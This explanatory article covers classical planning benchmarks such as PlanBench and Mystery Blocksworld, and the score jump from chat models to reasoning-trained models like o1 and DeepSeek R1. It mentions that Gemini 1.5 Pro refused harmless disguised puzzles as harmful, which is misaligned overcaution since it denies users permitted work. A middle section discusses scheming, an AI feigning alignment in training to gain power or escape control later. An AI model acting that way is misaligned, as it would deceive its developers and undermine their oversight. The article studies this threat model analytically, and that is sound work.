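# Classical planning benchmarks and the jump with reasoning-trained language models

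## Planning problems, the two kinds of model, and why planning matters for scheming

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, given a complete description of the starting situation and a list of available actions. For decades researchers wrote specialised search programs for such problems. From 2022 they also gave them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one small piece at a time. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that the best model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4, produced working plans only about 12% of the time, averaged over several sets of problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported that a language model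 solved more problems than the winners of the field's international competition.

A computer can check every answer to a classical planning problem, so the jump in performance with reasoning-trained language models is unusually well documented. The jump also matters for AI safety, because an AI would have to plan to deceive its developers over a long period.

### The parts of a planning problem

A *state* is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment; any fact not on the list is false. An *action* has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A solution, or plan, is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal facts hold, with each action's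 preconditions met when its turn comes. Classical planning makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the planner knows the whole state, every action has exactly the effects listed for it, and nothing else changes the state.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to rebuild stacks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, describe it as by far the most used example in the planning literature since the 1960s. They concede that it has little direct practical significance, but defend it as a clean setting for studying why planning is hard. Blocksworld is also the core of *PlanBench*, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built at Arizona State University to test language models. Their 600 Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks each.

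PlanBench's version has five kinds of fact: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it), the hand holds a block, the hand is empty. It has four actions. *Pick-up* and *put-down* move a block off and onto the table, while *unstack* and *stack* move it off and onto another block. Researchers write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the field's standard notation. With ?x and ?y standing for any two blocks, *unstack* looks like this:

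```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The hand can lift X off Y only if X is on Y, X is clear, and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds X, Y is clear, and the three facts marked "not" are no longer true. If s is the state before action a, add(a) is the set of facts that a makes true, and del(a) is the set of facts it makes false, then the state afterwards is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which removes the deleted facts from s and then adds the new ones.

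In a planning problem with three blocks, C starts on top of A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, which can be reached in six actions.

1. Unstack C from A. C is clear and the hand is empty, so the action is possible, and it leaves A clear.
2. Put down C. The hand is free again.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. Half the goal now holds.
5. Pick up A, which is possible only because step 1 cleared it.
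6. Stack A on B.

The problem is called Sussman's anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who made it popular, but *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) traces it to Allen Brown. The obvious approach is to finish one half of the goal and then the other, but this goes wrong in either order. If the planner first clears A and puts it on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B to C. If it first puts B on C, A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three. A good plan has to start on one half by clearing A, then leave that half unfinished while it puts B on C.

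### Any plan, or the shortest one

A classical planner is a program that reads a PDDL problem and searches for a plan. It computes the state that each possible action would produce from the starting state, then the states one action further on, and so on until it reaches one where the goal holds. It needs no built-in knowledge of blocks, so the same program can route trucks or schedule lifts if someone writes those problems in PDDL. Well-known examples are Fast Downward, which supplied PlanBench's reference solutions, and LAMA.

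Planning is difficult because the number of states grows rapidly as blocks are added. Three blocks allow 13 arrangements: six single towers, six with a pair beside a lone block, and one with every block on the table. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 501 arrangements for five blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. With 18 blocks there are more than half a quintillion. Searching every state soon becomes hopeless, so planners use heuristics, which quickly estimate how far a state is from the goal, and try the promising states first.

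One common way to get such an estimate is to assume that actions never make anything false. In the worked example, lifting a block would then leave the hand empty, and stacking B on C would leave C clear. The only actions needed would be to unstack C, pick up A and B, and stack each of them where it belongs. That gives an estimate of five actions, one below the true minimum of six. But a program can compute such estimates quickly for any problem in PDDL, and the method needs no information specific to blocks.

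Planning researchers distinguish *satisficing* planning, where any valid plan will do, from *optimal* planning, where only a shortest (or least-cost) plan counts. In Blocksworld, satisficing planning is much easier. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up solves any solvable problem, and Gupta and Nau point out that this takes at most two moves per block. They also give a slightly better procedure, which moves blocks straight to their final places when it can and otherwise sets one aside on the table. Its plans are never more than twice the shortest length.

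Finding a shortest plan is harder. Gupta and Nau proved that it is NP-hard, which means that a method that always did it quickly would also yield quick methods for a large family of problems known to be difficult. They were surprised to find that the difficulty doesn't come from clashes like Sussman's, where achieving one half of a goal spoils the other. Researchers had long used Blocksworld to illustrate these clashes, but they are easy to resolve. In the worked example, all three blocks start out of place, so each must move at least once. A move takes two actions, one to lift and one to set down, so the shortest possible plan has six actions, and a simple procedure finds it.

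Shortest plans are hard to find because of a situation Gupta and Nau call a deadlock. Suppose A sits on B, C stands beside them, and the goal is A on B on C. A already rests on the right block, but it has to wait on the table while B moves onto C, so two misplaced blocks take three moves. A single deadlock is easy to handle, but a large problem can contain many that overlap, and setting one block aside may clear up several at once. The difficulty lies in choosing the fewest blocks to set aside, which Gupta and Nau show is as hard as the known problem of removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no loops remain.

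NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size, so small problems can still be easy. Slaney and Thiébaux's specialized Blocksworld program finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks. With five blocks, even a blind search has only a few hundred arrangements to check.

Nearly all the language-model results that follow concern satisficing planning. In Blocksworld, a solver that knows the everything-on-the-table recipe can do this without search, though it needs careful bookkeeping, possibly over hundreds of steps. Corrêa and colleagues read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it often used this recipe. Solving Blocksworld this way is legitimate, but it is weaker evidence that a model can search among alternatives, which is a good reason to look at other domains as well.

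### How a program checks a plan

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. PlanBench and most later studies use a program called VAL, which starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and moves on to the next action. If a precondition fails, VAL can report the step and the missing fact. If the plan above had started with "pick up A", VAL would report that step 1 requires A to be clear. If every step can be carried out but the final state lacks part of the goal, VAL lists what is missing. When a model answers in English, another program first translates each sentence into a PDDL action by matching it against templates. If that program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

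A plan gets full credit if it works, even if it differs from a model solution. In one PlanBench problem, the red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, and the goal is to have orange on red. This takes four actions: pick up yellow, put it on the table, pick up orange, and put it on red. GPT-4's plan took six because it first moved red to the table unnecessarily. The plan is still valid, but it fails a separate PlanBench test that asks for the shortest plan.

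Corrêa and colleagues describe the remaining difference between planners and language models in terms of two guarantees that language models lack. A *sound* method returns only valid plans, and a *complete* one finds a plan whenever one exists. Checking every answer with VAL and discarding the invalid ones ensures soundness, but no comparable check ensures completeness, so a plan may exist even when a model finds none. In practice, classical planners also miss plans because they run out of time or memory on large problems. Researchers therefore usually compare planners and language models by *coverage*, the number of problems in a set for which each found a valid plan.

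### Disguising the names

A language model has read a great deal about blocks, tables and hands. It may produce a sensible-looking plan because the words suggest one, with little regard to the preconditions in front of it. To separate the two, the Arizona State group replaced the names of actions, facts and objects and left everything else alone, a method known as obfuscation. In Mystery Blocksworld the new names are unrelated English words: *pick-up* becomes "attack", *put-down* becomes "succumb", *unstack* becomes "feast" and *stack* becomes "overcome". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". A "randomized" version uses strings of letters and digits. This is the worked example in all three vocabularies:

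| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Randomized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | 9big8ruzarkkquyu C |
| 3 | pick up B | attack B | 1jpkithdyjmlikck B |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome B from C | 2ijg9q8swj2shjel B from C |
| 5 | pick up A | attack A | 1jpkithdyjmlikck A |
| 6 | stack A on B | overcome A from B | 2ijg9q8swj2shjel A from B |

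A classical planner treats these as the same problem because its search doesn't use the names. A person would find the version in the last column maddening but could still solve it on paper by following the stated rules.

The problem with the red, blue, yellow and orange blocks also appears in a version with disguised names, which GPT-4 failed. Its third step was to "attack" the block that corresponds to yellow, which was still sitting on orange, although "attack" works only on a block that is on the table. GPT-4's answers to the two versions can't show what effect the disguise has, because it also failed the same problem in PDDL with the ordinary names, where it tried to pick up orange from under yellow. Measuring that effect requires success rates over hundreds of problems.

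The ordinary and disguised English prompts differ in phrasing as well as names. The ordinary one explains the rules in conversational sentences about what a person can do with a hand and some blocks, while the disguised one lists the facts each action requires and changes. A gap between the two scores therefore mixes the effect of the names with the effect of the phrasing. The PDDL prompts allow a cleaner comparison because their problem definitions differ only in the names.

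Obfuscation also leaves a problem's structure unchanged, and a model may recognise that structure. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld from the pattern of its rules, even when every name was a random string. A model that does this can then use what it learned about Blocksworld in training. A high score on obfuscated problems therefore does not quite prove that a model reasoned from the rules alone, though a low score is good evidence that it relied on the names.

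### Chat models and reasoning-trained models

These experiments use two kinds of language model, and the difference between them explains most of the results. Developers first train both kinds to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. They then tune a chat model on example conversations and people's ratings so that it follows instructions helpfully. When asked for a plan, a chat model tends to write the first action almost immediately, because its training hasn't taught it to try out a draft first. A reasoning-trained model goes through further training with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good final answers. It learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers, where it can track the position of each block, notice that A is not clear, and start again. Only the final plan is graded. On some disguised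 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its entire allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens (word-pieces).

The two kinds of model differ in their training, not in whether they write text before the answer. A chat model can also write intermediate steps when asked. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked example that spelled out the state before and after every action, and asked it to answer in the same style.

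### Scheming, and where planning comes in

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" to mean that an AI performs well in training because doing so will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. He distinguishes this from looser kinds of deception. An AI may pretend to be better aligned with its developers' wishes than it is, for any number of reasons. It may also understand how its training works and aim for high reward simply because it wants the reward, whereas a schemer treats the reward as a means to something else.

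Carlsmith groups the requirements for scheming under three headings. The AI needs situational awareness, here an understanding of the process that is training it. It needs goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it. And it must pursue reward as part of a strategy for gaining power. Planning matters mainly for the third. Carlsmith says a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out how behaving well now serves a distant goal, and to keep checking for opportunities to escape or defect. In an earlier report on power-seeking AI, he had already listed "agentic planning" as one of three defining properties of the systems that worried him, alongside advanced capability and strategic awareness. He meant that such systems use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

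Scheming and Blocksworld both involve working backwards from a goal. To put block A on block B, for example, a solver must first clear A by removing block C. Valmeekam and colleagues divide real-world planning into discovering which actions exist and what they do, and putting a selection of them in a workable order. A PDDL problem specifies the actions and their effects, so the solver only has to select and order them. A schemer would have to do both parts, with an incomplete view of its situation and with overseers who might change their behaviour in response. A good score on Blocksworld is therefore evidence about one part of the planning that scheming requires.

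It is also unclear how much planning ability scheming requires. The reasoning "if I behave badly now, they will retrain me" is much shorter than most PlanBench problems, so a model might manage it while still being very bad at planning how to move blocks. Escaping human control and holding on to power would presumably take far longer plans, with many more ways to fail. Planning scores therefore seem to be better evidence of whether a model could carry out an ambitious scheme than of whether it could think of one.

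Planning is one of several abilities a model needs in order to scheme, and a model that is able to scheme may not be inclined to. Solving every problem in a test set shows that a model can order actions towards a goal it was given, but not whether it has goals of its own or what it would do to its overseers to achieve them. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is already goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human, so his estimate assumes most of the ability. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the model would have a motive to scheme and whether scheming would serve its goals, and no planning benchmark measures either.

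## Chat models on PlanBench, 2022 to 2024

By 2022 researchers had often claimed that language models could plan, usually based on everyday tasks such as cooking or organising a wedding. These tasks make poor tests because a model may remember a wedding plan, and a friendly reader will overlook a missing step. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench to reduce both problems. They generated random Blocksworld problems with a program from the International Planning Competition, where planning researchers compare their software, and turned them into English with fixed templates. The 600 problems need plans of 2 to 16 actions. PlanBench's second domain is Logistics, in which trucks move packages within cities and aeroplanes move them between cities. Both domains come in plain and obfuscated versions.

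Making a plan is only one of PlanBench's eight tasks, and GPT-4 did surprisingly badly on some of the others. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a starting state and a list of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right on 191 of 600 problems (31.8%). In another task, they put a problem and its solution in the prompt, then posed the same problem with the goal facts in a different order. GPT-4 only had to copy the solution, but it failed on 139 of 600 problems. InstructGPT-3, an older model that solved just 41 problems when it had to plan, did slightly better than GPT-4 at copying.

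### Scores from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

The Arizona State group has tested successive models on the same 600 problems, using two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the rules and the problem, and a one-shot prompt adds an example problem with its solution. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compiles the results from GPT-4 onwards, and Valmeekam and colleagues published the earlier ones. GPT-3, in the top row, is a text predictor that was not tuned to be a chat model.

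| Model | Release | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Jun 2020 | – | 6 (1.0%) | – | 0 |
| InstructGPT-3 | Mar 2022 | – | 41 (6.8%) | – | 14 (2.3%) |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | – | 54 (9.0%) | – | 4 (0.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | 8 (1.3%) | 37 (6.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 210 (35.0%) | 206 (34.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | 26 (4.3%) |
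| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 241 (40.2%) | 138 (23.0%) | 1 (0.2%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Dec 2023 | 3 (0.5%) | 68 (11.3%) | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | 143 (23.8%) | 101 (16.8%) | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 356 (59.3%) | 289 (48.2%) | 0 | 8 (1.3%) |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 205 (34.2%) | 76 (12.7%) | 0 | 15 (2.5%) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 213 (35.5%) | 170 (28.3%) | 0 | 5 (0.8%) |
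| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 329 (54.8%) | 346 (57.7%) | 0 | 19 (3.2%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 53 (8.8%) | 49 (8.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 376 (62.7%) | 284 (47.3%) | 5 (0.8%) | 21 (3.5%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the raw counts because some of the published ones are wrong. The Arizona State papers give GPT-4's 210 out of 600 as 34.6% instead of 35.0%, and the PlanBench appendix gives InstructGPT-3's 14 out of 600 as 0.23%, not 2.3%. The papers also tend to cut off decimals rather than round, so Llama 3.1 405B's best score usually appears as 62.6% instead of 62.7%.

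Scores on plain Blocksworld rose a great deal, but not steadily. With one worked example, GPT-3 solved 6 problems and GPT-4, released less than three years later, solved 206. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4 but solved only three more problems zero-shot. GPT-4 Turbo solved 31 more problems than GPT-4 zero-shot but 68 fewer with an example. Some of this variation is noise. On a test of 600 problems, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about four percentage points either way. Chance could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly below the older Claude 3 Opus zero-shot, but not why Llama 3 70B's score fell by almost two thirds when it was given an example.

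On Mystery Blocksworld there was no progress to speak of. With these prompts no model reached 5%, and the highest score in the summer of 2024 was still GPT-4's 26 problems from 2023. Llama 3.1 405B solved 78 more plain problems than GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt, and five fewer disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 plain problems zero-shot and not a single disguised one. GPT-3.5 mostly replied that the disguised problems had no solution. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at all, on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. (The disguised vocabulary includes "attack" and "pain".)

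The phrasing of the English prompts could explain part of this gap, but Valmeekam and colleagues also found a gap with PDDL prompts. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 106 problems with the ordinary names and 3 with the misleading ones. With an example, it solved 75 and 17. The names therefore affect performance, though the gap is smaller when the prompt includes an example that uses the misleading names.

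Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to solve one plain problem each, after showing them the rules and an example. Thirty-nine of them (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the task didn't require it. All 11 failed plans contained an action that was impossible at that point. In a follow-up study, 39 of 49 people (80%) succeeded without help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best chat model when given an example, scored 58%. People did better, but they were far from perfect on problems that the papers call simple. The study had no disguised problems, so it is unknown how far people's scores would fall on Mystery Blocksworld. The drop would surely depend on whether they had paper and how much time they were willing to spend.

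### Examples, written reasoning and extra training

Adding a worked example to the prompt usually lowered scores on plain Blocksworld, where eight of the eleven models tested both with and without one did worse with it. On Mystery Blocksworld, eight of ten models scored slightly higher with an example, and the other two stayed at zero. Valmeekam and colleagues also retested InstructGPT-3 on problems it had solved, using a different example in the prompt. Its accuracy dropped, which is hard to explain if the model had learned the rules from the prompt.

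Models solved more problems with many examples than with one. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested models on their own Blocksworld problems of three to seven blocks. GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none of them with one example and 43% with 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 35% to 48% with 40 examples, then levelled off or got worse with more.

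Another approach is to have the model reason in writing before or while it plans. When Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the state before and after every action, it solved 214 plain Blocksworld problems, up only from 206. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 54, or 9%, up from 26. They call this no significant improvement, but 9%, though still a bad score, is double the score without the written states. The 5% ceiling therefore holds only for ordinary prompts.

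Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested how specific such instructions have to be. They used an easy kind of problem in which every block starts on the table and the goal is one tower, so the solver only has to stack the blocks in the given order. The test problems had 3 to 20 blocks, while the examples in the prompts had two or three. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems with no help. Adding "let's think step by step" raised this to 5.0%, and a general demonstration of how to check each action raised it to 6.9%. A prompt that demonstrated the method of first putting every block on the table, which works for any Blocksworld problem, reached 51.3%, and one that covered only this kind of problem reached 59.3%.

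Stechly and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps only when the examples closely match the question, so the model can copy a pattern. Their results support this less clearly than they suggest. The general Blocksworld prompt produced most of GPT-4's gain, and it helped Claude 3 Opus more than the narrow prompt did (37.1% against 24.5%). Their other finding is stronger. Under every prompt, accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. The procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for three, so a person who understood it might make mistakes on a taller tower but wouldn't need new instruction.

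When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt explaining which plain word each disguised word stood for, it solved 10% of the disguised problems. GPT-4 could solve a third of the plain problems, so if language models are good at translating, the explanation should have closed most of the gap.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. After Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, or 20%. They describe the effect as limited, though GPT-3 had solved only 6 before fine-tuning. In a bigger effort, Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model on shortest plans from Fast Downward, and it solved 96% of new problems with 3 to 7 blocks and 67% of those with 8 to 20.

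Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, objected that some of the most optimistic fine-tuning results came from test problems very similar to the training problems, so a model could succeed by reusing pieces of plans from its training data. They trained a model on plans of 3 to 16 actions and tested it on plans of 17 to 32 actions, on two domains absent from the training data, and on two domains with disguised names. Fine-tuning alone failed on these tests. Written reasoning made more of the plans executable, meaning that each action was possible when its turn came, but no more of them reached the goal. The most effective method they found was reinforcement learning with a reward for overlap with a correct plan, which raised the share of valid plans on longer problems by 7%.

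### Approximate retrieval

The best-known explanation for these results comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that chat models do "approximate retrieval" rather than planning. Unlike a database, which returns a record exactly as stored, a language model builds text word by word from patterns in its training data, blending many texts into something new that resembles them. The result may look like a plan, and may even be one, but the model has not checked that each action is possible after the ones before it.

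Kambhampati bases his argument on how language models compute as well as on their low scores. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. Asked whether a statement follows from a set of logical axioms, which no program can settle in every case, it answers as quickly as it would a simple question. Search takes longer on harder problems, so a process that never takes longer can't be search.

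If this is right, a planning problem that is hard for a planner need not be hard for a language model, and vice versa. Difficulty for the model should depend on how closely the problem resembles the training text. The collapse on Mystery Blocksworld fits this very well, since the disguise changes only that resemblance. Kambhampati compares it to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested reasoning the first time someone asked it but now mostly tests whether the candidate has prepared. Changing the names creates a question that nobody could have prepared for.

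PlanBench's results on plan length are also consistent with this. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the plan lengths of all 600 problems with those of the problems GPT-4 solved, and found that it was not reliably better on problems with shorter plans, whereas any search program would be. They judged this from graphs covering a fairly narrow range of lengths, so the evidence is only suggestive.

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that can start from a faulty plan and repair it. LPG needed 15.8 search steps on average when it started from nothing. It needed 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's plans for plain Blocksworld, about a third of which were already valid, and 16.1 when it started from GPT-4's plans for the disguised problems. The plans helped only when the problems used familiar words, which is what we would expect from approximate retrieval.

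The group also marked GPT-4's plain plans under much more lenient rules, in which every action is always possible and no fact ever becomes false. About 39% of the plans still failed, more than half the number that had failed under the normal rules. Under the lenient rules, a plan fails to put orange on red only if it never includes the action "stack orange on red", which is worded almost the same as the goal.

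### Too little computation per answer

Spending the same time on every token also supports a different explanation, that a model may be capable of planning but not in the format of the test. A model that answers at once has a small, fixed amount of computation in which to choose each action, and it can't take an action back. Bohnet and colleagues similarly describe the task as producing the whole plan in one pass, without checking whether each move is possible. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) extends the point to written reasoning, which in chat models tends not to explore alternatives or return to an early mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues partly allow for this explanation. They remark in a footnote that reasoning step by step changes the nature of the prompt or the training, and their argument about time applies to a single token, not to a model that writes a thousand tokens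 before it answers.

One version of this explanation, that small errors accumulate, fits the PlanBench results poorly. In the standard illustration, given by Huang and colleagues, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 100 steps in a row right only 36.6% of the time. Suppose GPT-4 solves 35% of PlanBench problems that need eight actions. If its errors are independent, it gets each action right about 88% of the time, so it should solve 77% of two-action problems and 12% of sixteen-action ones. A drop that steep would be easy to see in the graphs, but Valmeekam and colleagues saw no reliable advantage on short plans.

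Stechly and colleagues have another argument against it. They gave models long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate answer is a single digit. Only 118 different one-step problems can occur, and every model they tested got all 118 right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions, even with worked examples, so they conclude that models have trouble learning the procedure, not carrying out its steps. This is good evidence, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a model that always gets 3 + 4 right in isolation could still be unreliable at the harder task of finding the right 3 and 4 inside a long expression.

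The inability to go back is a better explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 plain Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed, ran its plans through VAL, and returned the errors to GPT-4 for up to 15 further attempts. It solved 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback. If those 50 were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with a checker would solve about 88% of plain Blocksworld problems instead of 34%. However, VAL's feedback identifies exactly what is wrong with a plan, which is more help than time to think.

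Later work removed the outside checker. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models from October 2024 that wrote a plan and then checked it themselves, testing each action's preconditions and working out the next state. If the model found a fault, it tried again with the failed plan and its own criticism in its context. On PlanBench's plain problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Kambhampati had predicted that this wouldn't work, because a model that retrieves its plans would retrieve its criticisms too, and his group's earlier experiments with GPT-4 had supported this. The newer result counts against his prediction, at least for plain names and stronger models. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing on Blocksworld from the same method, so extra attempts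 seem to help only a model that can already check a step.

But more attempts helped little when the problems were disguised. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the VAL experiment with 50 failed Mystery problems, GPT-4 solved 5. It had the same 15 attempts and the same exact error reports, and the plans it needed were no longer than before. A shortage of computation can explain this only with an extra assumption, for instance that familiar words reduce the computation the model needs, and that without them it has to look up every rule afresh. That assumption is plausible, and it would also explain why the translation helped so little, since GPT-4 had to translate the problem, plan, and translate back. But accepting it means accepting much of Kambhampati's case, because the model's success on plain Blocksworld would then depend on the words.

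Having no chance to revise probably explains most of the chat models' failures on plain Blocksworld, and dependence on familiar names probably explains most of the collapse on Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version. The experiments couldn't show whether that dependence was built into language models or came from the way developers had trained them. If it was built in, a model trained to write and revise long drafts should still have scored near zero on Mystery Blocksworld, yet OpenAI's o1-preview solved just over half of the problems in September 2024. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) suggests that such training gradually compiles reasoning into retrieval. This explanation still relies on retrieval, but it no longer implies that models will fail when the names change.

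## o1 and DeepSeek R1 on the same problems

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, along with a smaller and cheaper model called o1-mini. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had run both on PlanBench's 600 problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning-trained model that anyone can download, and the same group tested it too.

Later models have overtaken all three. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged about 97% across four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. The scores below therefore reflect models from 2024 and early 2025, but they still show the jump from chat models most clearly because the models were tested on the same 600 problems.

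All prompts in this table are zero-shot. The first row gives the best score by any chat model on each version. The percentages again come from the raw counts where the papers give them.

| Solver | Blocksworld | Mystery | Randomized | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chat model | 376 (62.7%) | 5 (0.8%) | 0 | $0.02 to $1.80 |
| o1-mini | 340 (56.7%) | 115 (19.2%) | 3.5% | $3.69 |
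| o1-preview | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582 (97.0%) | 256 (42.7%) | – | $2.07 |
| Fast Downward | 600 (100%) | 600 (100%) | 600 (100%) | almost nothing |

### Plain and disguised problems

o1-preview missed 13 of the plain problems. The best chat model had missed 224, and about a fifth of the people who tried a single problem had failed it. The change on Mystery Blocksworld was larger still. o1-preview solved 317 of those problems, about five times as many as GPT-4 had managed with the disguise explained.

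On plain Blocksworld, o1-mini did worse than two chat models, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus. But on Mystery Blocksworld it solved 115 problems, while Llama solved five and Claude none. The plain scores alone don't show this advantage. They depend partly on familiar words, and reasoning training seems to have improved performance much more on the disguised version.

Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so its vocabulary could have been in o1's training data. To rule this out, Valmeekam and colleagues made the randomized version, with new names that no model could have seen. On this version, o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems. If it had only memorised the old names, its score should have dropped to zero, the same as the chat models'.

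The drop from 52.8% is harder to interpret. Some of it could be due to memorisation after all. But the randomized prompts also gave the rules in PDDL instead of English, and a string like "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr" takes many more tokens to write than "feast", which makes a long chain of thought even longer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the group's longer report of October 2024, reports that o1-mini scored only 3.5% on problems disguised with random strings. It lost most of the advantage over chat models that it had on problems disguised with words.

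Adding a worked example to the prompt also reduced the number of Mystery problems o1-preview solved, from 317 to 247, whereas most chat models had improved slightly with one. OpenAI had advised users to keep prompts for o1 simple and direct, and this result is at least consistent with that advice.

In Logistics, PlanBench's other domain, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 plain problems and 52% of the obfuscated ones. Both scores are close to its Blocksworld results, which suggests that the gain didn't come from training specific to Blocksworld.

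R1 matched o1-preview on plain problems but solved 61 fewer on Mystery Blocksworld, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its results also cleared up a question about what kind of system could reach such scores. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had called o1 "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models. They guessed that it might search among possible chains of thought before answering, much as the Go program AlphaGo searched among possible moves. They could not check this because OpenAI kept both the design and the chain of thought secret.

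DeepSeek published R1's method. Kambhampati and colleagues explain that R1 has the same architecture as a chat model and writes its reasoning token by token, the same way it writes its answer. It does not use an external search program. A model can therefore score 97% on plain Blocksworld and over 40% on Mystery without one, whatever o1 does internally.

### Larger problems and impossible ones

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 110 larger problems with the ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks, and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. It solved 23.6%, mostly problems that needed fewer than 28 actions.

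That is a much steeper fall than small, independent slips would cause. If a typical problem in the original set takes eight actions, a model that solves 97.8% of the set gets each action right about 99.7% of the time. At that rate it should solve around 92% of 30-action problems, so its accuracy per action must have fallen as the problems grew. The problems didn't require a clever plan, because the everything-on-the-table recipe would have solved all 110. But with 20 blocks, that recipe takes up to 80 actions, and the solver has to keep track of where every block is throughout.

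An OpenAI limit on reasoning tokens may also explain some of the shortfall. On Mystery problems, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens when the shortest plan was longer, but the number eventually levelled off. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the preview version had a cap, which would have reduced both its cost and its scores, including the 23.6%.

Kambhampati argues that a process which never takes longer on harder problems can't be search. The rise before the levelling off shows that o1-preview did take longer on harder problems. It also took longer when only the wording was harder, averaging 40 seconds on plain Blocksworld, 83 on Mystery and 111 on the randomized version. Fast Downward averaged 0.265 seconds on every version. o1-preview had become much better at handling unfamiliar names, but they still slowed it down.

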